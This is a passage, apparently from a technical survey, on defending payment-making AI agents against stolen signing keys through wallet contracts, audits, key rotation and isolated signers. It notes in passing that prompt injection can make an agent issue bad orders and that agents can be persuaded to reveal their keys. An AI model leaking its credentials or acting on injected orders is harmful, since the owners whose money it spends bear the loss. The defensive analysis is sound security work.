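When the thief buys from their own shop, they have no reason to check anything as the merchant. The check then has to happen on the buyer's side, before the money moves. A wallet contract that holds the buyer's funds can apply the acceptance rule to each payment and refuse those that fail. The blockchain's computers all run the check, so a stolen signing key doesn't let the thief skip it.

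Such a contract can also enforce simple limits without any proof. Lin and colleagues mention that BAID's Entrypoint can support payment permissions within defined limits. A wallet that refuses every payment above 2,000 dollars gives the same protection as the cap in the agent's code, takes far less computation than a zkVM proof, and works whichever program the thief runs. The laptop agent therefore doesn't need a proof of execution for its cap alone. Such a proof is more useful for rules that depend on data the contract can't see, such as a list of laptops the buyer ruled out in a private conversation.

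Suzuki's economic extension shows how a contract can limit what a thief takes. The agent's money is in an account that only the Solana program can debit, and the program has no instruction for withdrawing it. Each step costs 10,000 lamports. Starting from the 12 million lamports in Suzuki's long run, a thief who could also obtain the oracle's signatures could run about 200 steps before the balance reached the minimum of 10 million. The thief could use up the agent's allowance but couldn't transfer any of it to themselves. When Suzuki drained a test agent's account below the minimum, the program rejected the next step.

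Even if nothing blocks a bad payment, somebody may discover it afterwards. VeriTrade, the trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built, submits its evidence with each trade, and anyone can check it through a simple interface. They present this as a way to audit the agent, and don't describe the exchange refusing trades that lack evidence. A thief's trade would therefore go through, and the owner would learn of it when someone checked the evidence.

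*Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, describes a general procedure for such audits, built from several draft standards. The agent's side hashes a record of the agent's actions and writes the hash to a blockchain under the agent's ID. Anyone with the original record can later hash it again, compare the two hashes and confirm that the transaction is on the chain. This shows that somebody committed to the record at a certain time. Whoever writes the hash also supplies the agent's ID, so the auditor has to decide whether the writer's address may act for that agent. *Composition Note* leaves this decision to the verifier's rules. A thief with the signing key may well pass this check, because the thief can write from the agent's own address.

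A thief also has no reason to record anything, so an auditor who only checks the records on the chain would find them all in order. The auditor should start from the payments and look for a matching proof for each one, since a payment without a proof is the sign of a theft.

Recording the latest state warns the owner of a theft sooner. If a thief uses the stolen key to advance Suzuki's agent by one step, the real agent still has the previous state, so the chain rejects its next step. Suzuki's agent acted about every 20 minutes, so an operator watching for rejected steps would notice the theft within about that time. For an agent that buys one laptop a month, the warning would come much later unless the agent also took regular steps just to check for theft.

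Late discovery can still limit the damage, depending on what the thief bought. If the auditor finds a problem overnight, a merchant who ships the next morning can cancel the order, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment to the thief's own shop.

### Replacing a stolen key

Suzuki accepts theft of the signing key as a permanent loss. The network's weights come from the key, which also identifies the agent, so an agent with a new key would be a different agent. Deriving the new key from the old one doesn't help, because the thief can do the same calculation. The owner can only abandon the identity and its history and register again. Suzuki suggests that a future design could fix a separate recovery key at registration or give several parties joint authority to name a successor. Either approach would need fresh randomness that the thief doesn't have.

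BAID and *ERC-8004* agents can recover more easily, because their identifiers do not depend on the signing key. The owner uses a separate owner key to withdraw the old signing key and register a new one, and the agent keeps its name, commitment and history. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, key rotation likewise creates a new key pair, revokes the old credential and issues a replacement for the same identity. Credentials also expire, so a thief eventually loses access even if nobody notices the theft.

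A new key doesn't undo the thief's changes to the agent's state. If the thief made a purchase with the registered program, the chain now holds a hash of a state that only the thief knows. The real agent can't continue without that state, and nobody can recover it from the hash. The owner therefore also needs the authority to reset the recorded state, but a dishonest operator could use that authority to restore a budget the agent has already spent. The safest reset would probably count every payment that left the buyer's account, including the thief's, against the budget.

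The owner also has to find out how the thief got the key before putting a new one on the same machine. If the cause was a malicious package or a secret in a log file, the thief may get the replacement as well.

### Keeping the key out of the agent's process

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists theft of an agent's keys and credentials as a distinct class of attack, and attributes it to keeping long-lived authority in software that attackers can easily compromise. Keys leak through files, environment variables, logs and process memory, or because someone persuades the agent to reveal them. The paper recommends moving signing out of the agent's process.

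Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a system in which the language model and its agent never hold the key. The deployer runtime, which is software belonging to the company that runs the agent, hashes each output as it leaves and signs a record containing the hash, a nonce, an expiry time and the company's name. The agent can't fill in any of these fields. An intruder who gets control of the agent can still make it produce a bad order, but can't copy the key and keep signing after the company has shut the intruder out.

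This takes far less time than proving execution. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in which one agent called another, which used a tool and a small language model. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with the most demanding version of their evidence and 771 without any evidence. They ran everything on one computer, so the figures leave out network delays and the time a professional key-storage service would add.

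A separate signer protects the buyer only if it also enforces the spending limit. The runtime that Liu and Yu describe signs whatever the agent releases, including an order that came from a prompt injection. They present the signatures as evidence for investigating an incident, not as a way to prevent one. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, puts the policy check and the signing key in the same isolated component. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is void if the agent can reach the signing function without going through the check.

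An isolated key also gives the merchant no evidence about the operator. Liu and Yu assume that the company's runtime is honest, and the merchant cannot see whether the key is in a separate process. Isolation makes theft harder, while the program commitment limits what a thief or the operator can do with the key, so an agent that spends money should have both.

Liu and Yu also tested what a stolen key allows when one company's agent delegates work to another's. For example, a buyer's assistant might ask a shopping company's agent to order a laptop. In the simpler designs, only the shopping company signs the record of this delegation, so a thief with its key can invent a delegation from any buyer. In the stronger design, the buyer's side must also sign the complete record, which includes the hash of the order. In their test, the simpler design accepted a forged delegation and the stronger one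 rejected it. The stronger design requires the buyer's software to be online, and the delegation fails if it doesn't answer. A thief with both companies' keys can still forge the record, and a thief with only the shopping company's key can still rewrite records that stay within that company.

### What each stolen secret allows

A thief can do more or less damage with other secrets than with the signing key. The table shows what a thief can still do with each secret and how the owner or the verifiers can respond.

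| Stolen secret | What the thief can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Place any order with a merchant who checks only signatures; elsewhere, place orders that the registered program approves on inputs the thief chooses | The owner registers a new signing key |
| Owner key | Register a malicious program and a new signing key, after which every check passes | A separate key cancels the change during a waiting period; without one, the owner may have to start a new identity |
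| Hardware attestation key | Present any program as the registered one to verifiers who rely on hardware reports, and obtain the agent's signing key from a key service that accepts such a report; forged reports do not fool a verifier who requires a zkVM proof | Verifiers and key services refuse reports from the affected processors |
| Notary key | Invent model replies and web data for every agent that relies on the notary, though turning them into an order also takes the agent's signing key or control of its host | The operator names a new notary, which changes the program commitment or the configuration hash |
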